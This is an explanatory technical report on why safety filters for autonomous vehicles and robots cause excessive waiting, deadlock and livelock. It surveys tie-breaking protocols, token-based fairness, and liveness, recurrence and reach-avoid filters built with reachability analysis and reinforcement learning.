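A filter can also use a smaller margin without relying on anybody to yield, if it accepts a small, stated chance of a violation instead of allowing for the largest possible error. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Delft, explains that these probabilistic filters are less conservative than worst-case filters, but give up the strict guarantee and need an accurate model of the errors.

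Suppose a car estimates when the next oncoming car will arrive with a standard error of half a second, but the error could conceivably be as large as 6 seconds. If the car allows for the full 6 seconds, it waits 64 seconds on average, compared with about 15 seconds if it allows for three standard errors, or 1.5 seconds. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the oncoming car arrives more than 1.5 seconds earlier than estimated in about one case in 700. Real errors may not follow that distribution. For example, glare from a low sun can cause a camera to make the same large mistake many times in a row.

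Traffic rules are another way to exclude extreme cases. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assumes limits on what other road users will do. For example, it assumes that the car in front will brake no harder than a fixed maximum.

With the values used earlier, two cars at 30 m/s need a gap of about 77 metres. If the rule had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the gap would be 133 metres. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the rear car would have to fall back each time.

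In *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles using Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules*, Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues extend the idea to junctions. If the car with priority could still stop inside the area where the two paths cross, the other car must stay far enough back to stop before that area. If the car with priority can no longer stop before leaving the area, the other car need not allow for it stopping there. For example, a car at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, so if it has only 8 metres of the crossing area left, it will leave the area before it stops.

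This reasoning reduces waiting, but it fails if the other car brakes harder than assumed. RSS then protects the car from blame but not from a collision. Khayatian and colleagues note that the original RSS rules are hard to apply at junctions and merges and do not prevent deadlock among vehicles.

### Creeping forward

Human drivers often edge forward to show that they want to go. The cafeteria robot did something similar by accident. When a collision was imminent, it stopped driving forward but kept turning on the spot to look for a clear path. Trautman and colleagues found this useful in dense crowds, because people cannot tell whether a completely still robot is switched off or waiting for them.

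A stopping-distance filter barely restricts creeping. At 1 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² stops within 10 centimetres, so it can creep almost to the edge of the oncoming lane without breaking the filter's rule and wait there for a driver to yield. Going any further would put its front in the path of traffic before anyone has agreed to stop. An oncoming driver may also misread the movement and brake sharply or swerve.

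### Relaxing the margin when progress stalls

A filter could instead keep a large margin in normal driving and reduce it only when the vehicle gets stuck. Van Dolderen's thesis tests this on a simulated robot that has to pass between fixed obstacles with only an approximate estimate of its own position.

Van Dolderen starts with a control barrier function (CBF) filter that adds a safety margin for errors in the estimated position. The margin depends on how large the error can be and how quickly the barrier condition can change with position. The usual version uses the worst value of each anywhere on the map, so the filter treats every obstacle as larger than it is and may block a passable gap. Van Dolderen uses local values instead. If the robot still makes little progress near an obstacle, a supervisor lowers the speed limit and shrinks the margin by ignoring some of the steepest local changes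 in the barrier condition. It restores the speed limit and margin when progress and clearance improve.

The measure of conservatism is the free space the filter requires beyond the robot's own size. This fell from 0.97 to 0.34 metres (65.2%) in a world with narrow gaps, and from 1.08 to 0.34 metres (68.5%) among scattered obstacles. The robot reached its goal without colliding, while the standard filter left it stuck in both worlds.

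Local error bounds alone reduced the figures to 0.45 and 0.41 metres, which was most of the reduction. Those values were still too large for the robot to reach the goal without the rest of the method. Each result averages only three runs, and none of the obstacles moved. When the simulated position error increased by half, the robot got stuck again.

The worst-case safety guarantee no longer holds once the filter is relaxed. The thesis proves it only for a setting of 100%, at which the filter accounts for every local change, including the steepest. Below 100%, the margin may be too small for some positions the robot could be in. The setting averaged about 93% in the run with default settings, so the robot drove part of the way without the guarantee. The thesis also proves that every state permitted at a stricter level is permitted at the level below. This does not show that the extra states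 permitted at the less strict level are safe, or that the robot can always return to a stricter level from one of them. Driving more slowly makes a collision less harmful, but van Dolderen does not calculate how likely a collision becomes.

Even the 100% setting has weaknesses in practice. The program estimates the steepest change from sampled pairs of points and could miss a steeper one between them. The simulated error bound covers only 99.7% of errors, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, as noted in the thesis.

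Local error bounds can keep the original guarantee if they cover the error at each place, because they remove only unnecessary margin. The supervisor, however, cuts into the margin that the proof requires, in tight places where an error is most likely to cause a collision. This could be worse among people, since a crowd that blocks a vehicle for long enough would cause it to pass closer to them.

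### Who bears the risk?

A pedestrian could reasonably object that a vehicle which gets moving by relying on others to yield saves its owner time while putting pedestrians at risk of injury if its forecast is wrong. Stratton and colleagues found a milder version of this in Toulouse, where people took less direct paths when the robot moved faster and felt more uncomfortable when it drove faster and more directly.

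Trautman accepts part of the objection. He rejects models in which everybody gives way to the robot, because they would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In his own model, the robot is one member of the crowd and also makes room for others. If somebody keeps walking straight at the robot, the measurements eventually outweigh the model's initial assumption that this person will cooperate, and the robot goes around.

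This reply depends on having time to notice and react. The cafeteria robot drove at no more than 0.3 m/s under its reactive planner and could stop in half a second. A car at 10 m/s with the brakes from the earlier examples needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop, and a child who has not seen it may never yield. A filter can let the car approach on the assumption that people will yield, provided it can still stop if they don't. The car then enters their path only once they have visibly made room. This protects them from most of the risk, but they still have to step aside or wait, and if no one ever had to, the car would be back to waiting for an empty road.

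## Why do vehicles that are each safe block one another, and which rules prevent it?

Cars A and B are waiting at a four-way stop. A is heading north and B is heading west, so their paths cross. Each car is 3 metres from the crossing area and needs 4 seconds to get through it. Each filter lets its car enter only if no other car could reach the area within those 4 seconds. A car accelerating at 2 m/s² covers 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, so both filters reject every command to go, although A would leave at once if B were not there.

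Both safety proofs are correct, and neither filter would get stuck on its own, but each car is the other's obstacle. Small differences in position do not free them. If B stood 20 centimetres further back, it would need 1.8 seconds to reach the crossing area, which is still less than 4 seconds. B would have to stand 16 metres back before A's filter allowed A to move.

Two cars that are each safe can block one another because their situations are symmetric. Suppose cars A and B approach each other symmetrically and run the same software, which makes no random choices and does not treat left and right differently. A's sensor readings then mirror B's, so both cars issue the same command at the same moment. If one enters the space they both need, so does the other, and they collide. A filter that rules out the collision therefore keeps both waiting. Better sensors would not help, because the cars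 would still act alike.

Something has to make the cars act differently, such as a random choice, a convention about left and right, a small difference in speed that the cars enlarge, or a number such as a waiting time. Even if car A gets priority, its filter still rejects the command to go as long as it has to allow for car B setting off. For A to go, its filter must be able to rule that out, which is safe only if B follows the same rule.

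Vehicles that never stop can block each other too. Suppose two aircraft fly north side by side at the same speed and height, 300 metres apart, the smallest separation their filters allow. Each needs to turn towards the other to reach its airport. Both filters block the turn because it would bring the aircraft closer together, so they fly on in parallel past both airports, which is called a livelock. If one of them slows by 2 metres per second, it falls 300 metres behind in two and a half minutes and can then turn behind the other.

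### Chance and conventions

The simplest remedy is to have the cars choose at random. Suppose two cars are waiting at the four-way stop, and every 3 seconds each decides with probability one half whether to creep forward to signal that it wants to go. If exactly one car creeps, the other gives way. This happens in half of all rounds, so the cars need two rounds, or 6 seconds, on average. With four cars, exactly one creeps in only a quarter of the rounds, so the average rises to 12 seconds. The cars eventually get going with probability one, but there is no guaranteed limit on how long they wait.

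A convention avoids the lottery. If the car on the right goes first, A and B can tell at once which of them that is, because the rule distinguishes left from right. But the rule fails when four cars arrive together, as in the earlier deadlock example. The junction looks the same from every approach, so each car has another on its right and all four wait.

*Deadlock-free, safe, and decentralized multi-robot navigation in social mini-games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods for robots in tight spaces. In the paper, an encounter is a *social mini-game* if every combination of the robots' preferred paths conflicts for some length of time. Two robots that arrive together at a narrow door are in a social mini-game unless one of them has an equally good path that avoids the conflict.

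Their simulations put two robots at a doorway, at an intersection and in a hallway. These are the doorway results.

| Method | What breaks the tie | Runs with a collision | Runs with a deadlock | Deviation from preferred path | Last arrival time relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three collision-avoiding planners | Nothing | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| CBF filter with random perturbation | Chance | 0% | 0% | 1.87 m | 2.68 |
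| Planner with a right-hand rule | Convention | 0% | 0% | 0.16 m | 1.53 |
| Auction | Bids | 0% | 0% | 0.15 m | 3.37 |
| Central route planner | A coordinator | 0% | 0% | 0 m | 3.04 |
| Controller trained by reinforcement learning | Learned behaviour | 50% | 0% | 1.00 m | 3.50 |
| Chandra and colleagues' method | Difference in speed | 0% | 0% | 0.09 m | 1.005 |

The three planners that cannot break ties also deadlocked in every run at the intersection and in the hallway. One of them plans a few seconds ahead under CBF constraints, as the new method does, so comparing these two comes closest to isolating the effect of tie-breaking. Random perturbation always freed the robots, but it pushed them almost 2 metres off course at a doorway about half a metre wide. Right-hand rules are more orderly, but according to Chandra and colleagues, many fixed-order schemes cannot handle more than three robots.

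### Breaking the tie with speed

Chandra and colleagues' own method works before the robots stop. Suppose two robots of length l are each a distance d from the point where their paths meet, and both drive at about speed v. The slower one arrives after d/v seconds. By then the faster one must have cleared the point completely, so it must have driven d + l. The ratio of their speeds therefore has to be at least

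> ζ = (d + l)/d = 1 + l/d

When the robots are one length from the crossing point, the faster one must drive twice as fast as the other. At four lengths, a ratio of 1.25 is enough. For example, if two 5-metre cars are 20 metres from the crossing point, one can keep driving at 10 m/s while the other slows to 8 m/s. Acting early therefore makes the correction much smaller, but the method always uses a ratio of 2, the value needed at the last moment.

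Each robot recognises a tie by measuring the angle between the line joining the two robots and their relative velocity. This angle is zero in a symmetrical approach and grows as the speeds diverge, reaching about 0.32 radians (18 degrees) when one robot is twice as fast as the other. If the angle is below roughly 0.3 radians, the robots make the smallest combined change in speed that leaves one twice as fast as the other. For example, robots driving at 1.0 and 0.9 m/s change to 1.16 and 0.58 m/s. Both stay on their paths. They don't need to exchange messages, because each can measure both speeds and do the same calculation.

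If the speeds are exactly equal, there are two equally small changes, and the robots have no way to choose between them. The method then switches to a central auction, in which the highest bidder moves first. Chandra and colleagues expect exact ties to be rare, but the need for an auction confirms the symmetry argument, because it shows that the robots can't break a perfect tie on their own. Measurement errors could cause problems more often, because if the speeds differ by less than the error, each robot may conclude that it is the faster one and accelerate. Chandra and colleagues leave such errors to future work.

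The method is called deadlock-free, but its liveness condition doesn't rule out two parked robots. It requires one robot's speed to be at least twice the other's, which is true when both speeds are zero. The condition prevents moving robots from slowing down together, but it cannot make stationary robots start. That depends on the planner, which separately rewards reaching the goal.

The mathematical argument applies to two robots in a symmetrical encounter. For three, Chandra and colleagues found by experiment that speeds in the ratio 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 work at a doorway. They also ran five doorway trials at different speeds with two small model cars. The cars got through in the three trials that satisfied the speed ratio and failed in the other two. In a separate simulator where learned controllers drove the robots, scaling the speeds in this way succeeded in 76% of doorway runs and 96% of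 intersection runs. The researchers attribute the failures to the learned controllers, which have no hard safety guarantee. They state that their guarantees are only local and that the approach works only in certain layouts, such as doorways, hallways and intersections.

Chen and Chandra (2025), in *LIVEPOINT*, apply the idea to robots that see their surroundings only as a cloud of points from a lidar or depth camera. A barrier function keeps the robot a minimum distance from the nearest point, and the same angle test triggers the change of speed. They report no collisions or deadlocks for simulated flying robots in doorways and intersections, where the planners they compared it with failed. The theorem behind the speed ratio still covers only two robots. Their formulation also requires every robot's command to be non-zero at every step, but a robot could meet that requirement while circling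 in front of the door.

### A protocol for a whole road network

A small speed difference can decide which car goes first in one encounter, but the car that yields may have to yield every time. *Rules of the Road*, by Karena Cai, Tung Phan-Minh, Soon-Jo Chung and Richard Murray, aims for the stronger guarantee that every car reaches its destination. It adapts a classic computer science problem, the "drinking philosophers", in which neighbours must share resources so that each eventually gets what it needs.

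The cars drive on a grid of cells in discrete time steps. Each can accelerate, brake, turn or change lanes. In every step, they follow this procedure.

1. Each car picks an *intended action*. It scores its options against ten ranked requirements, with safety and traffic law above progress. At this point it ignores whether a lane change would conflict with moving cars, since otherwise it would never propose one in traffic.
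2. The cars establish *precedence*. On a road, a car further ahead decides before the cars behind it, and cars level with each other have equal precedence. "Further ahead" cannot go round in a circle on a single road, so these local comparisons always give a consistent order.
3. A car that wants to change lanes sends a *conflict request* to any car beside or behind it whose intended action clashes with its own. It may not do so if the lane change would be dangerous even with the other car braking fully.
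4. The cars in the conflict compare *token counts*. A car's count rises by one in every step in which it makes no forward progress and returns to zero when it does. The highest count wins, and a car's identification number settles ties.
5. The winner changes lanes if the move also passes the safety check. A car that received a request and lost must brake. Any other car that cannot take its intended action may drive straight on or brake.

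Safety depends on a *backup plan*, which is to brake as hard as possible until the car stops. No car may take an action that would leave itself or another car without a safe backup plan. If every car starts with a safe backup plan, every car will always have one, by the same kind of induction as for a single filtered car.

The token counts prevent starvation, in which a car waits forever because others keep going first. A car gains one token for each step it waits and drops to zero when it moves. Suppose car A has 2 tokens and is waiting to move into the right lane, where C has 5 and D has 3. C has the most, so it moves on and drops to zero. A now has 3 tokens and D has 4, so D goes next. A then has 4, and whichever car takes D's place has just moved and starts from zero, so A wins the next comparison. Cars that have waited longer can go before A, but newcomers cannot keep overtaking it.

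### Why every car eventually moves

The proof starts at the exits and works outwards. On a road that contains destinations, the car nearest to its destination has nothing in its way and can leave. That makes room for the next car, and so on back along the road. On a road that ends at a junction, the front car can go once its light is green and there is space on the other side, and the cars behind it follow.

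If no group of roads depends on itself, the proof can put the roads in the order they clear, starting with roads that have exits, then the roads that feed into them, and so on. City blocks don't allow such an order because the roads around them can form a loop. Cars on the north side of a block may be waiting for space on the east side, where cars are waiting for space on the south side, and so on back to the north side. If every cell around the block is occupied and every car needs the next cell, all the cars are safe but none can move, and no token count can create space.

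The proof therefore needs an empty cell in every loop. A car moves into the gap and leaves a new gap behind it, so the gap travels backwards round the block and each car gets its turn. The paper ensures this by requiring

> N < M − 1

where N is the number of cars in the entire network and M is the number of cells in its smallest loop, not counting junctions. If the smallest block has 20 such cells, the guarantee covers at most 18 cars, however large the city is. The bound allows for the worst case, in which all the cars end up around the same block. The journal version of *Rules of the Road* also promises progress only in sparse traffic.

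The simulations used more cars than this bound allows. They covered a straight road, small city blocks and large city blocks, with 100 runs of 250 time steps each. There were no collisions or deadlocks. On average, 77% of the cars reached their destinations on the straight road, 36% on the small blocks and 43% on the large blocks. New cars kept arriving until the end, so those that had not finished were not necessarily stuck. The runs suggest that the bound is far stricter than necessary, but they can't replace it, because they don't show whether the remaining cars would arrive or how full the streets can get before traffic deadlocks.

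The density limit is only one of the assumptions. Each of them excludes a way for the argument to fail.

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Traffic is sparse | The cars fill a loop of streets and none has space to move |
| Every vehicle follows the protocol | A driver ignores A's request, however many tokens A has |
| Messages contain no errors | Two cars both believe they have lost and brake, or both believe they have won |
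| Every junction has traffic lights | Cars on different roads have no order of precedence |
| No obstacle stands on a drivable cell | A double-parked van blocks a single lane and everyone behind it |
| Cars leave the network at their destination | A car that stops to let out a passenger blocks those behind it |

The assumption about traffic lights rules out the four-way stop from the start of this section and a power cut like the one in San Francisco. A protocol for either case would need another way to order cars that arrive from different roads.

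A designer could prevent a lost message from causing a collision by making each car brake unless it has received confirmation that it won. But two cars that never receive confirmation would then wait forever. The paper lists imperfect sensing, pedestrians and cyclists as future work.

### Some vehicle moves, or every vehicle moves

Bozga and Sifakis (2022) prove a weaker form of progress in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*. A central coordinator, called the Runtime, has access to the position and speed of every vehicle. In each cycle, it assigns each vehicle a stretch of free road along its route. The stretches do not overlap, and each vehicle moves only as far as it can while still able to stop within its stretch. These rules prevent collisions, but they would also allow every stretch to be too short for any vehicle to set off.

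To exclude this, they add two conditions. A vehicle must move if its free stretch is at least a certain length, and if all vehicles have stopped, the Runtime must find such a stretch for at least one of them. With a cycle of one second, acceleration of 2.5 m/s² and braking of 3.4 m/s², that length is about 2.2 metres. From these conditions they conclude that there is always a vehicle with a positive speed. (Strictly, all of them may stand still for a moment, until the next cycle.)

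The theorem does not show that the Runtime can always meet the theorem's condition. In the loop of full streets, no vehicle has 2.2 metres of free road ahead, so no coordinator could meet it. Even when the theorem applies, its guarantee does not extend to any particular vehicle.

Four cars are at a junction that only one can cross at a time, and each crossing takes 4 seconds. A, B and C are shuttles that circle the block and return to their stop lines 8 seconds after leaving the junction. D needs to cross once. The Runtime lets A cross first, then B, then C. After 12 seconds, A is back, and the Runtime lets it cross again. This cycle can repeat forever while D waits at its stop line. At least one car is always moving, so the requirement that the Runtime find space for some car never applies. D starves even though the system meets the theorem's definition of progress.

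Bozga and Sifakis treat this kind of fairness as a separate question and look to traffic rules for the answer. Under their rules for an all-way stop, a car must stay stopped if a car at another stop line has waited longer. If both have waited equally long, the car at the lower-ranked entrance stays. D cannot starve under these rules, because when A returns after 12 seconds, D has waited 12 seconds and A has waited none, so A must stay and D can go. A fixed ranking also avoids the problem with "the car on the right goes first", because one entrance always ranks highest, so the order of priority cannot form a circle.

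But the rule only determines when cars must stay stopped, and does not make the car that has waited longest set off. Suppose D breaks down at its stop line, or waits there for remote assistance, as some Waymo cars did at dark traffic lights. D's waiting time remains the longest, so the same rule that guarantees fairness among working cars keeps A, B and C stopped too. An exception could help, such as making a car lose its turn if it has not moved within 10 seconds, but the other cars would still need a guarantee that it will not set off just as they do.

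In their later *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis remove the central coordinator. Each vehicle detects only its surroundings and is responsible for driving safely in the space that the right-of-way rules give it. This is much closer to real traffic, but the earlier argument for progress does not carry over directly, because no component can detect that every vehicle has stopped and give one of them space.

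### Finding a deadlock after it has formed

Cars that exchange messages can also break a deadlock after it forms. Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues, who extended RSS to junctions, combine its rules with a procedure that lets connected cars detect and resolve deadlocks without a central coordinator.

A common way to detect a deadlock is to draw an arrow from each vehicle to the one it is waiting for. At a four-way stop where everyone yields to the right, the arrows go from A to B to C to D and back to A. This closed loop means that none of the four can go until one stops waiting. If the cars share which vehicle each is yielding to, they can detect the loop immediately.

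The cars can then break the loop with a rule they all stored in advance, such as letting the car with the lowest identification number go first. This works at the four-way stop because the junction is empty and the cars only need an order in which to cross. It does not work for the loop of streets filled with cars, where the arrows look the same but the car chosen to go first has nowhere to go. Some car would have to reverse, turn off or take a different route.

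A loop detector would also miss the starvation of D. D waits first for A, then for B, then for C, but none of them waits for D, so the arrows never form a loop. Detecting starvation requires a record of how long D has waited, such as the token count in *Rules of the Road*.

### Human drivers

Human drivers do not take part in any such protocol, so they do not answer conflict requests and have no token count. A car that assumes they never yield faces the long waits described earlier.

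Chandra and colleagues instead make the robot responsible for the whole change of speed. Suppose a person walks towards a doorway at 1.2 m/s. If the robot approaches at 1.0 m/s, it slows to 0.6 m/s, half the person's speed, and follows the person through. If it approaches slightly faster than the person, at 1.3 m/s, it should speed up to 2.4 m/s, twice the person's speed, and go first. The Clearpath Jackal, the wheeled robot in their tests with people, cannot do this because its top speed is 1.5 m/s. A car has a stronger engine, but doubling its speed near a junction because another driver is slightly slower would be hard to defend.

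In the demonstrations, the robot slowed to let a person through a doorway and sped up at an intersection when the person hesitated. With a standard planner, the robot touched the person at the doorway. At the intersection, it stopped in front of the person and moved on only after the person stepped back. These examples show that the behaviour is possible, but they don't show how often it works with people who have not seen the robot before.

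Always slowing down also has a drawback. If drivers learn that a driverless car gives way whenever they push in, they can take its turn every time, and it may end up in the position of D. The car needs some way to claim its rightful turn.

Human drivers have one advantage over a fleet of identical cars because they rarely behave alike. When two of them stop for each other, one looks up sooner, edges forward or waves the other through, which breaks the tie. Two cars from the same company have the same software, margins and reaction time, so they are more likely to hesitate together. A rule shared across the fleet can fix that, but it doesn't bind a human driver waiting at the same intersection.

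When driverless cars share the road with human drivers, a rule that people already know, such as "whoever arrived first goes first", is more likely to work than a hidden token count, because both the car and the driver can work out the order from what they see. But the driver may remember the order differently or ignore it, so the car must remain able to stop until the driver has visibly given way.

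## Can a filter enforce progress as well as safety?

A filter can enforce both, but only from states in which a single strategy gets the vehicle to its goal in time while avoiding every forbidden state. From any other state, it can enforce at most one of the two. The filter must be able to recognise the states where such a strategy exists, and it needs a controller that can carry out the strategy. It can then leave the driving software unrestricted until the last moment at which the strategy would still work.

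### The last moment to leave

Suppose a shuttle can drive at any speed from 0 to 5 metres per second and must reach a stop 100 metres ahead within 60 seconds. The drive takes 20 seconds at top speed, so if the shuttle is still parked after 40 seconds, it has to leave at once. A safety filter would let it stay parked, but a *liveness filter* would command 5 m/s at that moment, and the shuttle would arrive just in time.

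*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a method for calculating this last moment for vehicles with more complicated motion. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use it to build liveness filters. The calculation starts from a function ℓ(x) that is positive outside the goal region and zero or negative inside it, such as the distance to the region's edge. The value function is

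> V(x, t) = max over disturbances d, min over commands u, of the lowest ℓ that the vehicle attains between time t and the deadline T

The disturbance represents anything the vehicle does not control, such as wind or model errors, within stated bounds. If V is zero or less at a state, the vehicle can reach the goal from there in the time left, even under the worst disturbance. These states form the *backward reachable tube*. For the shuttle, the tube shrinks as the deadline approaches, until only the goal region is left.

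For the shuttle at position p, with no disturbance, V = 100 − p − 5(60 − t). This is how far short of the stop the shuttle would be at the deadline if it drove at top speed from now on. While the shuttle is parked at p = 0, V rises from −200 by 5 every second and reaches zero after 40 seconds. If a headwind could take up to 1 m/s off its speed, the 5 in the formula would become a 4, and the filter would have to act after 35 seconds instead of 40.

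With more complicated dynamics, a computer works backwards from the deadline, where V equals ℓ, by solving

> min{ ∂V/∂t + min over u, max over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d), ℓ(x) − V } = 0

Here f is the velocity of the state. Where the first term is zero, V stays constant along a trajectory with optimal commands and an optimal disturbance. The second term keeps V from exceeding ℓ, because the vehicle's closest approach is at least as close as its present position.

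While V is negative, any command is acceptable for a moment. At V = 0, the vehicle remains able to arrive only if the command keeps V from rising. When V is positive, no command can guarantee arrival in time.

The simplest liveness filter switches at V = 0 to the command that lowers V fastest. A smoother version considers the commands that hold V at zero and picks the one closest to the nominal command. Borquez and colleagues also propose a blending filter, which imposes dV/dt ≤ −γV at all times. This is a control barrier function (CBF) constraint with the sign reversed. For the shuttle, dV/dt = 5 − u, so the constraint becomes u ≥ 5 + γV. The table compares the switching filter with a blending filter with γ = 0.05 per second, for a nominal controller that always commands zero.

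| Time | Switching filter sends | Blending filter sends |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 s | 0 | 0 |
| 30 s | 0 | 2.0 m/s |
| 40 s | 5 m/s | 3.2 m/s |
| 50 s | 5 m/s | 3.9 m/s |
| Arrival | After 60 s | After about 57 s |

The shuttle arrives even though its driving software never outputs a command to move. Ligatti and colleagues allowed for this special case, in which a monitor can finish the task itself.

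### The rocket and the robot

Borquez and colleagues tested their liveness filters on a simulated rocket that had to reach a landing zone within one second. Its nominal controller saved energy but missed the zone. The rocket has six state variables, too many to calculate V on a grid, so they trained a neural network to approximate it. Training took about two hours. They then computed a high-confidence bound on the network's error.

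The filters brought the rocket to the landing zone or very close to it, with the switching filter ending slightly outside. That filter could change the command only every 0.0005 seconds, so it sometimes switched slightly too late, and switching at V = 0 leaves no margin for delay. Switching earlier, at V = −0.1, solved the problem. The blending filter avoids the problem by correcting earlier, and the paper recommends it with a large γ. A small γ keeps the rocket close to full thrust the whole way, which uses far more energy.

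They also ran a small wheeled robot, a Turtlebot 4, through a field of obstacles to a goal, using their safety filters but no liveness filter. The robot reached the goal because its nominal controller steered it there, so the test is no evidence that a liveness filter works on real hardware.

The rocket simulation had no disturbances. Its liveness calculation contained no forbidden states, so it would not have stopped the rocket from flying through the ground on its way to the pad.

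### Coming back in time, again and again

For tasks with no final destination, the recurrence filter of van Wijk and colleagues lets a system leave a required set if it always returns within a time T.

- The *required set* contains the states in which a function h is zero or positive.
- The *return controller* can steer the system back into that set.
- The *barrier* is the value that h would have after T_b seconds under the return controller. The filter keeps this value from becoming negative with an ordinary CBF constraint, so the system never strays too far to get back in T_b seconds.
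- The *clock* runs while the system is outside the required set and returns to zero when it is back. When the clock reaches T − T_b, the return controller takes over.

The proof is that T_b seconds are left at the takeover, and the barrier has ensured that this is enough time to return. The filter evaluates the barrier by simulating the return controller in every cycle. This avoids computing a reachable set over the whole state space, but the filter counts only the returns that this controller can complete.

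In their test, a simulated racing drone has to fly through two gates. It locates itself with a forward-facing camera and must never go longer than T = 6 seconds without seeing one of seven beacons. The return horizon T_b is 2.2 seconds, so the filtered nominal controller may run for up to 3.8 seconds with no beacon in view. The return controller took over twice. Near the first gate it made the drone climb and level out until a beacon came into view, and near the second it made the drone descend. The drone got through both gates and met the 6-second limit. This was a single run of a simplified drone that moves in a vertical plane.

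### The parked car again

A drone that hovered in front of a beacon forever would also meet the time limit, because its clock would never start. Van Wijk and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that if the return controller keeps the system in the required set, the set meets the recurrence condition for every T. If the required set is "places with good satellite reception", a car can therefore satisfy the filter by staying in a parking bay with a clear view of the sky.

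Leaving the set does not ensure progress either. Suppose a shuttle may not be without a radio signal for more than 30 seconds, and the road ahead has a 100-metre gap in coverage. The nominal controller drives at 2 m/s. The return controller drives at 5 m/s to the nearer end of the gap, and T_b is 12 seconds. When the clock reaches 18 seconds, the shuttle is 36 metres into the gap, so the return controller drives it back to where it entered. The clock resets, the shuttle sets off again, and the cycle repeats. The shuttle always meets the requirement but never crosses the gap, which is a livelock.

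A shorter return horizon doesn't help. With T_b = 8 seconds, the shuttle can't reach either end of the gap in time from the middle 20 metres, so the barrier keeps it out of that stretch.

The required set therefore has to be chosen so that the vehicle must move. If the set contains only the far side of the gap and T_b is 20 seconds, the return controller takes over after 10 seconds, when the vehicle is 20 metres into the gap. It drives the remaining 80 metres in 16 seconds, so the vehicle crosses in 26 seconds with the same slow nominal controller.

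For a longer trip, an engineer can use successive waypoints. The clock resets only when the vehicle reaches a waypoint, and the next waypoint then becomes the required set. Van Wijk and colleagues prove that a single set can meet the recurrence condition if and only if the vehicle can return to the set within T from every state in it. The corresponding condition for a route is that the vehicle can reach the next waypoint region in time from every state in the current one, so that the guarantees for each leg combine to cover the whole route.

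The waypoints have to remain separate requirements. In the drone simulation, the seven beacons form one required set, so seeing any of them resets the clock. If a shuttle's two stops were grouped this way, the shuttle could meet the requirement by staying at the first stop and never visiting the second.

Recurrence also does nothing to prevent collisions. The theorems concern only when the system returns, and the barrier depends only on where the return trajectory ends. If the return controller's path to the next beacon led through a gate post, the barrier would remain positive. An engineer could add a constraint that checks the whole path for obstacles, but the filter would then have to satisfy two requirements that can conflict.

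### Why two filters cannot simply be stacked

In the earlier example, the shuttle has 60 seconds to drive 100 metres to its stop. If a lorry blocks the whole road 60 metres ahead, the shuttle can stay safe indefinitely by not moving. According to the value function above, which leaves out the lorry, it can also reach its stop in time. It cannot do both, because it would have to drive through the lorry to reach the stop.

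Suppose a lorry blocks the path of a shuttle that has a deadline to meet. If the safety filter is applied last, the shuttle stops at the lorry and misses the deadline, but if the liveness filter is applied last, the shuttle hits the lorry. If both constraints go into one optimization problem, no command satisfies them both once the shuttle is at the lorry and has no time to spare.

Stacking can fail even when a clear route exists. Suppose a side street leads around the lorry and makes the trip 150 metres long, or 30 seconds at top speed. The parked shuttle can still arrive safely and on time if it leaves within 30 seconds. But the liveness filter, which does not account for the lorry, does not intervene until 40 seconds have passed, which is too late for the detour. Between 30 and 40 seconds, each filter accepts the state, although the shuttle can no longer meet both requirements.

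Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that in some states, one sequence of commands reaches the goal and another avoids all forbidden states, but no sequence does both. An engineer therefore cannot find the states from which a vehicle can reach the goal safely by solving the two problems separately and keeping the states common to both solutions.

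### The reach-avoid set

The set that the filter needs is the *reach-avoid set*. A state belongs to it if some strategy brings the vehicle into the goal region at some time τ and keeps it out of every forbidden state up to τ. Let w(x) be a function that is positive in forbidden states and zero or negative elsewhere. The value function then becomes

> V(x) = min over strategies and arrival times τ of max{ ℓ at time τ, the highest w up to time τ }

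The set contains the states where V is zero or negative. The outer maximum prevents a good arrival from making up for a collision. If w measures how far the shuttle is inside the lorry, a trajectory that enters it by 0.3 metres scores at least 0.3, however far it later gets into the goal region. In discrete time steps, the same function satisfies

> V(x) = max{ w(x), min{ ℓ(x), min over u of V(next state) } }

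A state is good if it is not forbidden and the vehicle is either already at the goal or can move to another good state. For the shuttle with the side street, adding the deadline to this calculation correctly shows that it should leave at 30 seconds.

The definition of the reach-avoid set does not cover what happens after the vehicle reaches its goal. For example, a car might pass its goal, a waypoint, at 20 m/s with a wall 10 metres beyond it. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop and will hit the wall. Its earlier states are still in the reach-avoid set because it reached the waypoint without a collision. Hsu and colleagues point out that the set can include such states, from which the vehicle cannot stay safe for ever. They regard this as useful for rules that apply only up to some point, such as "do not enter the junction until cross traffic can see the car". For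 a final destination, the goal should contain only states in which the vehicle can stay safe, such as "at the stop and stationary".

### Learning the set

Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for grid calculations at about five continuous state variables. They instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from many simulated attempts. The program normally maximises a sum of rewards, such as a reward for arriving and a penalty for a collision. In their tests with a moving point, policies trained on such sums gave reasonable results only if the penalty was the right size, and even then the paths often ran close to the obstacles. When two thin obstacles blocked the way, these policies failed to steer around them from the central area. The policy trained on the reach-avoid value function was right nearly everywhere, because that function measures exactly what the designer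 requires.

The equation for V does not guarantee that step-by-step learning converges. They therefore add a discount factor λ just below 1:

> V(x) = λ · max{ w(x), min{ ℓ(x), min over u of V(next state) } } + (1 − λ) · max{ ℓ(x), w(x) }

One can read 1 − λ as the probability that the attempt ends at the current step, in which case the vehicle succeeds only if it is already at the goal. This makes the learned set smaller than the true set, which it approaches as λ approaches 1.

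That guarantee applies to exact calculations. When it used neural networks, the program sometimes predicted success from states where its own policy then failed. The false-success rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two simple cars, 20% for a simulated lunar lander, and 23.3% for a game in which one car tries to reach a goal before another catches it.

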